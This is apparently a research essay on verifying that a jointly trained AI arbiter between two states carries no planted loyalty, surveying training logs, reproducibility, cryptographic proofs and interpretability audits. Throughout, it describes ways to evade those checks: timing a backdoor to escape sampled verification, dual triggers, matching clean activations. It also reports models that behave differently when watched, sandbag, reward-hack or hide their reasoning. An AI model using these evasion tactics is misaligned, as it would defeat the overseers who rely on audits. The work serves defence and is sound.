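Checkpoints saved once a day would leave long gaps in which A could interfere. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that logs every training step. Each entry records the data used and a fingerprint of the weights before and after the step. It incorporates the previous entry, so nobody can rewrite an early entry without changing all the later ones. The weights at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next, so if A swapped in an altered copy, the log would have to show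 the swap as a false training step, which B could expose by repeating that step.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On the largest, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. By repeating only 1% of the steps, it almost always detected added, removed or replaced training data in the amounts that poisoning usually takes. However, those changes were spread evenly over the run, and a swap could be confined to a single step.

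In the practical version, a deliberately scrambled program writes the log, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter what the program does. That assumption may be reasonable for researchers competing on a public leaderboard, but B would be safer against a state if it wrote its own copy of the log on its own machine.

A should also have no time to prepare the log for a check. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer publishes a hash of each batch of checkpoints, and the checker then picks which parts to examine using random numbers generated after publication. *OVIG* (2026) also makes the trainer commit before learning what the checker will choose. AI chips might eventually record snapshots of their own memory, which would be harder to fake than a log kept by the operator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this is one to five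 years away.

### Two keys

When the run ends, A and B need to make sure that neither can change the arbiter alone. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that encrypts everything leaving a site with one key from each side, so nobody can read it unless both cooperate. In their version, a state gets its model back once the model passes inspection. A and B would instead keep both layers of encryption in place permanently and run the arbiter only inside the shared site.

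If the same rule covered every checkpoint, A would have no private copy to retrain or edit. It would also lose the shared starting point that makes subliminal learning work best, and it couldn't test filings on the real arbiter until it found one that won. B would face the same restrictions, so its engineers could study the arbiter only at the site, with A's engineers present.

Joint custody also gives each state a veto. If A expected to lose an important case, it could withhold its key. Harack and colleagues mention giving further keys to neutral parties. If any two of three keys could open the arbiter, neither state could block access alone. But A could then change the arbiter without B by winning over the neutral party. Harack and colleagues also expect that each state might insist on the right to wipe the site's memory by itself, in case of an attack. Unless the states kept a sealed backup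 elsewhere, either could then destroy the arbiter at any time.

### Secrecy and inspection

Nearly every step requires one state to show the other something it would rather keep secret. A's code may reveal how it trains its best models, and B's case files describe its power grid. Harack and colleagues treat this tradeoff between transparency and security as the central political difficulty for some AI agreements. Joint construction removes part of the difficulty, because both states have to know how the arbiter is built anyway. But A might then hold back its best methods, which would make the arbiter less capable.

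A neutral site helps because neither state has to let the other into its own data centres. There, they could run an agreed checking program that reads the secret files, reports only "pass" or "fail", and then deletes everything. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which hides data from the machine's owner and lets others confirm which code is running. But Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

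The parties would probably disagree about the checking program. B wants to keep its tests secret so that A can't train the arbiter to pass them, but A wants to read B's program to make sure it doesn't copy anything out. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides inspect the code, and that each be allowed to run automated checks on any parts the other keeps hidden.

Human assessors could take over when the programs can't settle a question. They would read the secret files and send out a single yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside the building. Assessors' memories can't be wiped as a computer's can, so the report discusses barring them from working for any state or major AI company for some years. It also discusses making them live at isolated sites, which it describes as unworkable in most cases.

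Cryptography can let the parties check a training run without a trusted building. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such a proof can show that every training step used the committed data and weights and updated the model correctly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a version that reveals little more than hashes and whether the run followed an agreed policy.

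These proofs protect the data but not the training method (*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, 2025), which is what A most wants to hide. They are also slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes up to a second per step for a model with 10 million weights, and an arbiter might have 10,000 times as many. A proof about hidden data would not reassure B anyway, because that data might contain the poison.

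### What exists so far

Nobody has yet put all these parts together. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computations on one rack of H200 chips (Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*). Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes the results, including failures. The neutral data centre is still only a proposal. Harack and colleagues think construction could begin immediately, but they know of no publicly available solution to some of its security problems.

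Scher and Thiergart concluded that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research before use, but they think engineers could design and test a secure processor to fit beside existing chips in under two years. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes a workshop of about 40 people who mostly agreed on what to build first, and calls the verification field tiny and short of money. The participants found essentially no researchers in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties. If B were China, it would have to train its own experts before it could rely on what its witnesses saw.

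### Limits are easier to check than loyalties

Most of these designs are meant to check compliance with limits on AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers rules on large-scale development and use, including how to check whether declared work is what the operator says and whether undeclared work is going on. Scher and Thiergart chose three goals: locating AI chips, ruling out large training runs, and confirming that an evaluation is genuine. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) has the same three goals. A program can count chips or computing operations and compare the total with a limit, but nobody knows how to write one that reads an arbiter's files and reliably determines whether the arbiter would favour A in an important case.

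Whistleblowers might do more to expose a planted loyalty than any of the devices. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes can help verify a wide range of claims. At least one of A's people would have to know about the loyalty, and the treaty could protect and reward anyone who reported it, though A would have every reason to let few people know.

One of the claims Amodo lists for verification is close to what B needs: that training is following the agreed code and data. Harack and colleagues would also check the training plan beforehand and evaluate the finished model afterwards, but they leave the content of those evaluations to others. If A's approved cases contained a loyalty that B had missed, every hash would still match and every log entry would be true. A could also point out that B had witnessed the whole run and signed for the result.

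## Could each party repeat the training and get the same model?

In their 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested to Shulman that two hostile parties could inspect all the data and feedback that went into a model, retrain it from scratch, and confirm that they got the same weights. He compared this to several people compiling the same source code and checking that the results match. He added that in many of the most important cases, the parties would be unwilling to share their data. This is less of a problem for A and B, because each already reads the other's training cases.

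Shulman called this too optimistic because people have deliberately inserted vulnerabilities into open-source projects, where anyone can read the code. Even a history of every change and every team meeting might not be enough, though each record gives someone planting a loyalty another chance to slip up.

If B repeats the arbiter's training and gets exactly the same weights, B knows that the agreed code, data and random seed produced this model, so A did not add a hidden stage, swap a checkpoint or edit the weights. A match would not rule out poisoned examples among the approved cases, because B's copy would have learned from them too.

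*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) describes a language model trained so that anyone could repeat any step and get the same result. According to the paper, this kind of check does not remove a model's biases, but lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present. That claim seems too strong for hidden loyalties, because harmless-looking data can teach a model a preference that no one would find by reading the data.

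### Why two honest runs give different models

If A and B each ran the same recipe, their weights would probably differ even if nobody had cheated. One cause is rounding, which also makes a compiled model differ slightly from its original. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different GPUs add the pieces in different orders, which changes the rounding and can change the total. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that three Nvidia GPUs gave slightly different scores to the possible next words, even with a method meant to reduce such differences.

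Donaghy and colleagues describe several other causes. One is the calculation a × b + c, which some chips round once and others round twice. On a machine that keeps three digits, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 comes to 0 if the machine rounds the product to 1.51 first, and to 0.0029 if it rounds only at the end. Another is that Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, while Nvidia's normally don't. The same random seed also gives different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU, so choosing a seed by joint coin flip would not by itself give A and B the same starting weights.

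Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous step, so tiny differences can grow. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that two runs of the same setup that differ only in such small ways produce meaningfully different models. A retrained model also gets some examples wrong that the earlier model got right. Two copies of the arbiter trained without tampering might therefore disagree about close cases, which are the ones A would want to bias.

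B can't solve this by accepting any result that is close enough. Rounding differences in an honest run spread across all the weights, and so do the effects of a hidden training stage. If B allowed enough difference to accept an honest run, it might also accept a model with a hidden loyalty.

### Making the repeat exact

Early attempts at exact repetition used small models. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got identical results from three types of Nvidia GPU, using models with up to 117 million weights. They calculated with more digits than they needed and then rounded the intermediate results, which removed most of the differences between chips. A difference could remain only if a number fell almost halfway between two rounded values. For those numbers, the trainer recorded which way it had rounded, and the checker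 rounded the same way. If A and B used this method, B would have to make sure that A had recorded choices only for such numbers.

Developers can now repeat the training of much larger models exactly on the same kind of machine. *DASH* (2026) describes this as increasingly standard in industry, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* says that the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end. In October 2026, Nvidia published a guide to exactly repeatable pretraining at scale, which *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) cites. The data must also stay in the same order, even if some chips fail and the builders continue with fewer. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a tool that keeps each training batch the same when the number of GPUs changes.

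Reward-based post-training is harder to repeat because the model learns from answers it writes itself. If B's copy words one answer differently, everything it learns afterwards may differ. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced much of this variation to the number of requests a chip handles at once, which changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company rewrote the code responsible and got identical answers in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-weight model. The first version of the new code reduced the chips' throughput by about 61.5%. The company later worked with another project to make reward-based training fully reproducible.

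All of this is still not enough if A and B each insist on using their own chips. Donaghy and colleagues wrote a library of operations that give identical results on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. It always adds numbers in the same order and uses one rounding rule. Where chips differ in capability, the library matches the least capable one. It also calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result does not depend on how a chip divides the work.

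With this library, the researchers trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 Nvidia H100 chips for about 28 days. They published the data, the code, a fingerprint of the model after every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Engineering problems stopped the run several times. Each time, they went back to a checkpoint, repeated some steps and confirmed that the fingerprints matched.

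### What a full repeat would cost

Exact repetition on one kind of machine is fairly practical. *DASH* reports that requiring it can lower throughput by up to 37.9%, and describes a way to run the part of the calculation that causes the slowdown up to 1.28 times as fast. Even if throughput fell by 37.9% for the whole arbiter run, training would take 145 days instead of 90.

Making training exactly repeatable across different chips slows it much more. Donaghy and colleagues found that their method was about five times slower than ordinary optimised training on the same 48 chips, not counting the fingerprints, which took about 6 seconds of each 28-second step. They reached this speed only by using 8-bit whole numbers for most of the calculations, which left the model somewhat worse at predicting text than an ordinary version trained on the same data. At five times the normal duration, A and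 B's 90-day run would take about 15 months, and a full repeat on the same number of chips would take another 15.

The arbiter would also be much larger. Training one with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2,300 times as much computation as Donaghy and colleagues used to train their model. They expect to make the method faster, especially the fingerprinting, but nobody has shown that it works at that size.

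B and several neutral states could repeat different segments of the training at the same time, because each segment can start from a checkpoint saved during the original run. Donaghy and colleagues propose something similar, with many volunteers each checking a few steps. The checkpoints would be large, because an exact restart needs the running averages that guide each update as well as the weights. At 10 bytes per weight, as in Donaghy and colleagues' model, each checkpoint of the arbiter would be about a terabyte. Saving 10,000 of them would take about 10 petabytes, which two states could afford.

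### Repeating only a sample

B might save money by repeating randomly chosen segments. Suppose the run has n segments, A has tampered with m of them, and B repeats k. The chance that B misses every altered segment is about

(1 − k/n)^m.

With 10,000 segments, the results are as follows.

| Segments A altered | Chance of catching A by repeating 5% | Share B must repeat for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
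| 1 | 5% | 99% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 0.5% |

Sampling works well against changes spread over much of the run, like those in Liu and Sharma's tests, but poorly against a loyalty planted all at once. Each of the 10,000 segments would contain 1.5 billion tokens and last about 13 minutes. The smallest hidden stage estimated earlier would take 31 seconds, so A could fit it into one segment. B would then have to repeat nearly the whole run to be 99% sure of catching it.

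B could improve its chances by choosing some segments deliberately and the rest at random. A loyalty planted late has less honest training after it to wear it away, so B could repeat all of post-training and the last tenth of pretraining, along with a random 5% of the rest. This would take about 14.5% of the compute needed to repeat all of pretraining, plus the compute for post-training, and would catch any tampering in the stages B repeats completely. A might respond by planting the loyalty just before the last tenth, where B would have only a 5% chance of catching it. It is uncertain whether the loyalty would survive the remaining 1.5 trillion tokens, because in experiments some backdoors have faded under clean training and others have lasted. B could also repeat every segment next to a restart, since restarts give A an excuse to handle the files.

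A mismatch would not prove that A had cheated. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, notes that bugs or hardware glitches can corrupt a large training run without being noticed until much later. B could repeat the segment on other machines to find out whether the fault was in its own repeat or the original run. If it was in the original, A could still blame a glitch. The two states could avoid arguing about this by agreeing in advance to go back to the last matching checkpoint after any mismatch. Going back would remove the altered weights, but A could try again. B should therefore run its checks during training and demand more of them after each unexplained mismatch.

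### Earlier shortcuts

Before exact repetition was practical, researchers looked for checks that could tolerate small differences. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed one called proof of learning in 2021. The trainer saves checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. The checker repeats some of the steps, usually those that changed the weights most, and accepts each one if

distance between the repeated weights and the saved weights ≤ tolerance.

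The method was meant to let a trainer prove that it had trained a model, for example in a dispute over who owned it. In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues showed how to fake the proof. A cheat who already had the finished model could invent earlier checkpoints and slightly alter the training examples so that repeating each step gave a result within the tolerance. This could take less work than the original training.

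A would find that attack harder if both states had published hash commitments to the data before the run, because it could no longer alter the examples. But the tolerance would still allow a small dishonest change. Donaghy and colleagues add that proof of learning could miss a backdoor, because a few data points can be enough to plant one. Exact repetition removes the tolerance but not the sampling problem.

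In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a statistical check that does not require repeating the training. A model tends to predict an example unusually well just after training on it. The effect fades as training continues, so each checkpoint contains rough evidence of which data the model trained on recently. A checker can compare this evidence with the declared order of the data.

This might expose A if it claimed to have used B's cases but left them out. It is much less useful against secret additions. Liu and Sharma point out that signs that a model trained on all the declared data do not rule out that it also trained on other data. In their tests, the statistical method could not reliably detect added data.

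### Proving the run with cryptography

B could avoid repeating the training if A supplied a zero-knowledge proof that every step followed the agreed recipe. A would do most of the computation, and B could check the finished proof very quickly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving a model was trained correctly is much harder than proving it produced a single answer correctly, because training takes far more computation, often uses randomness, and builds each step on the one before.

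*zkDL* (2023) claimed to be the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare several later systems with their own.

| System | Size of the model | Time to make the proof | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | 3.5 million weights | 328 seconds per step | The training step followed the rules |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds per step | The training step followed the rules |
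| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds in total | The finished model gets a certain score |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds in total | The finished model gets a certain score |

Donaghy and colleagues' training run had 80,957 steps. At the speed Kaizen achieved on a model with less than 1% as many weights, proving that many steps one after another would take more than two years. Verifying a Kaizen proof is much faster, taking about 0.13 seconds.

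The last two rows list much larger models, but Liang and colleagues prove only how a finished model scores on a test, not how it was trained. The trainer first commits to the finished weights. The auditor then chooses test questions, and the trainer proves what score the model gets without revealing its weights. Because the weights are already fixed, the trainer cannot adjust the model to suit the questions. The times in the table are estimates that add up separate measurements of the main operations, which used made-up numbers in place of a real model's weights.

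This would be useful to a regulator who isn't allowed to see a company's model. B would gain little, because B can already run its own test cases on the arbiter at the shared site. A loyalty that B's cases don't trigger would not affect the score. Liang and colleagues also warn against treating their certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

Proofs of training may become practical for the later stages first. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* calls fine-tuning the natural starting point, because some methods change only a small set of added weights. It also describes a way to combine the proofs of all the steps into one certificate. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, such a proof would fail if the trainer used an example outside the agreed data, skipped or reordered an update, or changed the settings. These checks would catch most of what A could do secretly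 during post-training, but A and B would still need another way to check pretraining.

Proving only some of the steps takes less computation than proving them all. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* describes earlier systems that did this for randomly chosen parts of the training. Like repeating a sample, this would probably miss a single altered segment.

### Would separate chips give an independent check?

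If B repeated the run with A's software on chips from A's suppliers, the same hidden flaw could affect both runs, and the weights would still match. Thompson's compiler posed a similar problem because it could pass on a backdoor that appeared nowhere in its source code. In 2005, David A. Wheeler published diverse double-compiling, a method for detecting such backdoors.

Suppose A gives B a compiler as both source code and a finished binary, and B also has a different compiler that A has never touched. B first compiles A's source with its own compiler, producing a new version of A's compiler. The new version's machine code will differ from A's binary, but it should do the same job. B then compiles A's source twice more, once with the new version and once with A's binary. If A's binary has not been tampered with, the two results should be identical, because compilers that behave the same way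 produce the same output from the same source. If the binary contains Thompson's backdoor, the results will differ, because only the binary's output will contain the backdoor. A could defeat the test only by corrupting B's compiler in a matching way.

The basic idea also applies to training. If A trained the arbiter on its chips and B repeated the run on chips from a different supplier, a hidden circuit that changed the weights during A's run would make the two results differ.

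But in Wheeler's method, the two compilers can produce different machine code at first, because the second round of compiling removes the difference. A trained model does not go on to train the next one, so there is no second round, and the two runs have to match exactly the first time. A and B would need to agree on how to round every number and in what order to add them. With those rules written down, each state could write its own library and test it against the other's, which would be safer than sharing one. The library that Donaghy and colleagues used is proprietary, and the hardware they list does not include Huawei's AI chips, which China would probably want to use.

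B also could not repeat the run at home, because it would end up with a private copy of the arbiter. A would then demand one too, which would defeat the purpose of joint custody. B would have to bring its chips to the shared site, repeat the segments there, and leave the results behind.

Once the arbiter was in operation, the two states could also run every case on both A's chips and B's chips and compare the answers, which would take little compute for 1,000 rulings a year. This would catch a backdoor that depended on an altered chip, unless both sets of chips had the same alteration. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports identical results from one major type of layer on three generations of GPU, though all three came from Nvidia.

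Even after a perfect match, B would have more left to check than a programmer using Wheeler's method. When the results from two compilers match, the programmer can read the source code to see what the program does. B could read the 10,000 cases used in post-training, but one person would need more than 80,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text without a break, and even then B would not know how the arbiter had learned to rule.

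## Could audits and interpretability find a loyalty in the finished model?

B can't predict from matching weights how the arbiter will rule, so B also has to examine the finished model. A black-box audit needs only the arbiter's answers. In a white-box audit at the shared site, B's engineers could also read the weights and the activations, which are the numbers each layer of the network produces as the model processes a case.

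The auditors want to know whether the arbiter treats A differently from comparable states when A's interests are at stake. A ruling for A doesn't by itself show different treatment, because A will sometimes be in the right. Detailed knowledge of A doesn't show it either, because the arbiter needs that knowledge for its job.

### Swapping the names

B can invent a case in which it accuses A of exceeding the cap, then make a copy in which A accuses B on the same evidence. Over many such pairs, B calculates

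tilt = share of cases in which the arbiter clears A − share in which it clears B.

An honest arbiter should score about zero. The loyalty described earlier, which wins A 60% of close cases instead of half, would clear A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, a tilt of 20 percentage points. B would need about 76 pairs of close cases for an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Real disputes would take three years to provide that much evidence. Even a loyalty that won A only 52% of close cases should be detectable with about 1,900 pairs, which another AI system could write. B could use fewer pairs by reading the probability the arbiter assigns to each verdict, since a single verdict is partly luck.

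B should also swap in other states that resemble A in size and legal system, to check whether the arbiter favours only A or goes easy on every large country, which would be a different problem. Lamerton and Roger used this kind of control on their model that was loyal to a politician. When their automated auditor had both the politician's name and the activating condition, three of its four scores separated him from four substitutes. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports no meaningful separation when the auditor had only the name.

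The same thing could happen to B. If the loyalty depends on an unusual citation of grid records and B's invented cases don't contain it, B will measure no tilt. B could build its cases from A's real filings, which might contain the citation. But a backdoor tied only to the citation would clear the filing whichever state's name was on it, so B would still measure no tilt. To find the backdoor, B would have to remove or reword parts of a filing one at a time and see whether the ruling changed for no good reason. A could defeat that test by planting two triggers, either of which would be enough on its own.

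Swapped cases may also look fake. The arbiter has learned about A's ministries and power stations, and a file that moves them to B would contradict that. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in tests that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. In January 2026, Petri's developers made its scenarios more realistic so that models would be less likely to recognise a test, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. B would have to rewrite whole case files convincingly, and a loyal arbiter might still recognise some of them as tests.

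### Blind audits

Blind audits measure how often investigators find a hidden behaviour without being told what it is, whereas a name-swap test starts from a suspicion. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then had four teams investigate. The objective was a form of reward hacking, earning high scores in training without doing what the scores were meant to encourage. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, and the fourth team, without that access, did not.

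With only four teams, skill or luck could explain part of the difference. But *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. B would start with an advantage over black-box investigators because it would have the arbiter's weights and data.

Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent that investigated 56 models. The researchers made these by planting 14 behaviours in a 70-billion-weight model, each in four ways. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is close to what B fears. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it, and all had further training not to admit to it. The agent, which ran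 on one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could do besides ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
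| Write the start of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Read summaries of audits by Petri | 30.9% |
| Push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful methods, a helper model wrote the prompts in bulk. Without the helper, the same methods did no better than ordinary conversation.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training, and with those models no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A's loyalty would probably be closer to the second, harder case, because A also supplies examples, in the form of worked cases that show how to rule.

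White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones, which seems to conflict with the earlier result. One reason may be that Marks's successful teams also had the training data, which the agent did not. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to form the right hypothesis even when it had relevant evidence. This failure should matter less to B, which already has a hypothesis.

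One group of models in the collection gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent made the models write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. By following up on this, the agent identified the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs on models with the milder training.

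B could likewise have the arbiter write hundreds of filings in A's name and look for recurring oddities, such as the unusual citation. B could then add each oddity to its name-swap tests as a candidate trigger. A's honest filings would also contain stylistic quirks, so B might have many candidates to try.

### Probes and steering

The simplest white-box tool is a linear probe, which turns the activations at one layer into a single score:

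score = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₙaₙ.

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and researchers choose the coefficients c₁ to cₙ so that the score is high in one situation and low in another. Together the coefficients define a direction in the space of possible activations.

Researchers at Anthropic used simple probes to catch the company's sleeper agents. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* calls it an open question whether probes would also catch models trained to withstand such tests. More recently, *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reported a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time.

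A loyalty may not produce such a clear signal. An arbiter with a mild preference for A might give A's evidence more weight, and nothing in its activations would mark the ruling as misconduct. B also has no examples of disloyal rulings to fit a probe to. It could use general questions about favouritism instead, much as Anthropic used general questions to fit a probe for its sleeper agents, but the resulting direction might not carry over to rulings.

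If a probe found a suspicious direction, B might try to switch the loyalty off by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations as the model runs. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They built a direction from the six questions behind Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single steering adjustment disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but B wouldn't know the trigger.

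This counts against the hope that B could disable a loyalty without fully understanding it. The probe may still work as a detector, because reading a signal is a different task from removing its cause. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers, so B might harm the arbiter's reasoning without noticing.

Steering can also produce false confessions. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the agent wasted time on these confessions. If B obtained a confession from the arbiter this way, A could reasonably reject it.

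### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe activations as a combination of a few ingredients, called features:

activations ≈ sum of (strength of feature × direction of feature),

where most of the strengths are zero at any moment. Researchers then label each feature according to the kinds of text that make it strong.

Autoencoders were little help across AuditBench's whole collection of models. Their best result came from models that were sceptical of specific AI laws. The agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary conversation, and in 8 with a list of active features, several of which concerned AI governance and criticism of government. With other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15. Some models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected answers. For these, the autoencoder showed features about the format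 of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

Features related to A would be strong in all of A's cases, whether or not the arbiter was honest. B would learn more by comparing the features in each swapped pair. If a feature for unreliable evidence was strong when B filed a document and weak when A filed the same one, B would know to investigate that feature next.

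Features describe the model's activity on the cases B has tried, but B would prefer to read the weights directly and learn what the arbiter would do in every case. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why this is difficult. A network represents many concepts in a limited space, so some concepts that never occur together are still strongly connected. These accidental connections are useless or even harmful to the model. In one of Anthropic's commercial models, many connections went unused across millions of tokens. A connection that served a rare trigger would also go unused, so B could not identify it by watching which connections were active.

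### Comparison with an earlier checkpoint

B might have more success looking at what post-training changed. It can subtract the earlier weights from the later ones, or run both versions of the model on the same text and compare their activations. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses an earlier version of a model to find behaviours that fine-tuning added, without any of the fine-tuning data. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a similar result by Minder and colleagues, whose AI agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

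Researchers have also made progress on poisoned data that reads as harmless. In November 2026, *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, reported a method that identifies the planted trait without a prior description of it. They had both clean and poisoned datasets from Draganov and colleagues, whose filtered answers had still taught models to admire Ronald Reagan. B could use its own cases as the clean set, but these would also differ from A's for innocent reasons.

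The arbiter would be harder to examine than most fine-tuned models, because post-training would teach it the whole treaty, and a slight preference for A would be a small part of that change. At the shared site, B could try to isolate the preference by repeating the post-training from the same checkpoint, identical except that A's cases are left out, and comparing the two models. Post-training takes little enough compute that B could repeat it several times, leaving out a different batch of A's cases each time. If leaving out one batch made the preference disappear, B would know which cases to reread.

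But subtraction can't reveal a loyalty that both versions contain, such as one from poisoned pretraining text. A could also prepare for the comparison by training the backdoored model to have the same activations as a clean one, even when the trigger is present. *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes models trained this way. Comparing the weights might still show that something had changed, but not what.

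### Reconstructing the trigger

Some tools try to recover the trigger itself. Microsoft's scanner, for example, looks for fixed phrases that the model has memorised.

Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than by exact wording. They assumed the investigator already knows the harmful action. They searched for a change to the model's activations that causes this action without the trigger, then compared the change with an autoencoder's features to interpret it. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

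B would meet their assumption, because it knows that the action it fears is a ruling for A. But an arbiter has many proper reasons to find "no breach", such as a reliable meter reading or a weak accusation. A search for what produces that verdict would also find these reasons, and B would have to sort through them for one that the treaty doesn't allow.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of techniques against many kinds of backdoor, including one designed to evade detection. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably uncovered the backdoor itself. B would find it hard to use a flag without a trigger. It would justify a delay, but A could call it a false alarm, and B couldn't show anyone else a biased ruling.

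### Turning internal activity into text

The newest tools translate activations into words. One kind, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In AuditBench, the agent received an oracle's descriptions of each target's activations on 50 prompts. Oracles were among the strongest white-box tools and beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On the models that were sceptical of AI laws, they raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 runs to 14 in 16. Oracles lost this advantage on models with the stronger training against confessing, where white-box tools on average did slightly worse than ordinary conversation.

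Another kind, the Jacobian lens, identifies which words a layer's activity is pushing the model towards. It measures how small changes at that layer affect what comes later, and averages the effects over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave poor readings. The new version showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they describe the result as preliminary.

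Such a lens would work well for B if the arbiter was reasoning about A's advantage without writing it down. B could look for words about A's interests while the arbiter was answering a question about meter readings. The lens would be less useful against a backdoor that links a citation directly to a verdict, because there may be no intermediate step to read.

### The state of the tools in December 2026

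In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on research that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that turn their internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced a similar change of focus at Google DeepMind.

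Black-box methods have meanwhile become less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

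These findings weaken one of B's precautions, requiring the arbiter to give its reasons before its verdict. An arbiter that can silently do work that would take a student 40 minutes might decide a close case first and then write reasons to fit. AISI tested models that were instructed to omit things, and the report gives no figures for how often models omit things in ordinary use. But a planting party could use training to give the arbiter such an instruction.

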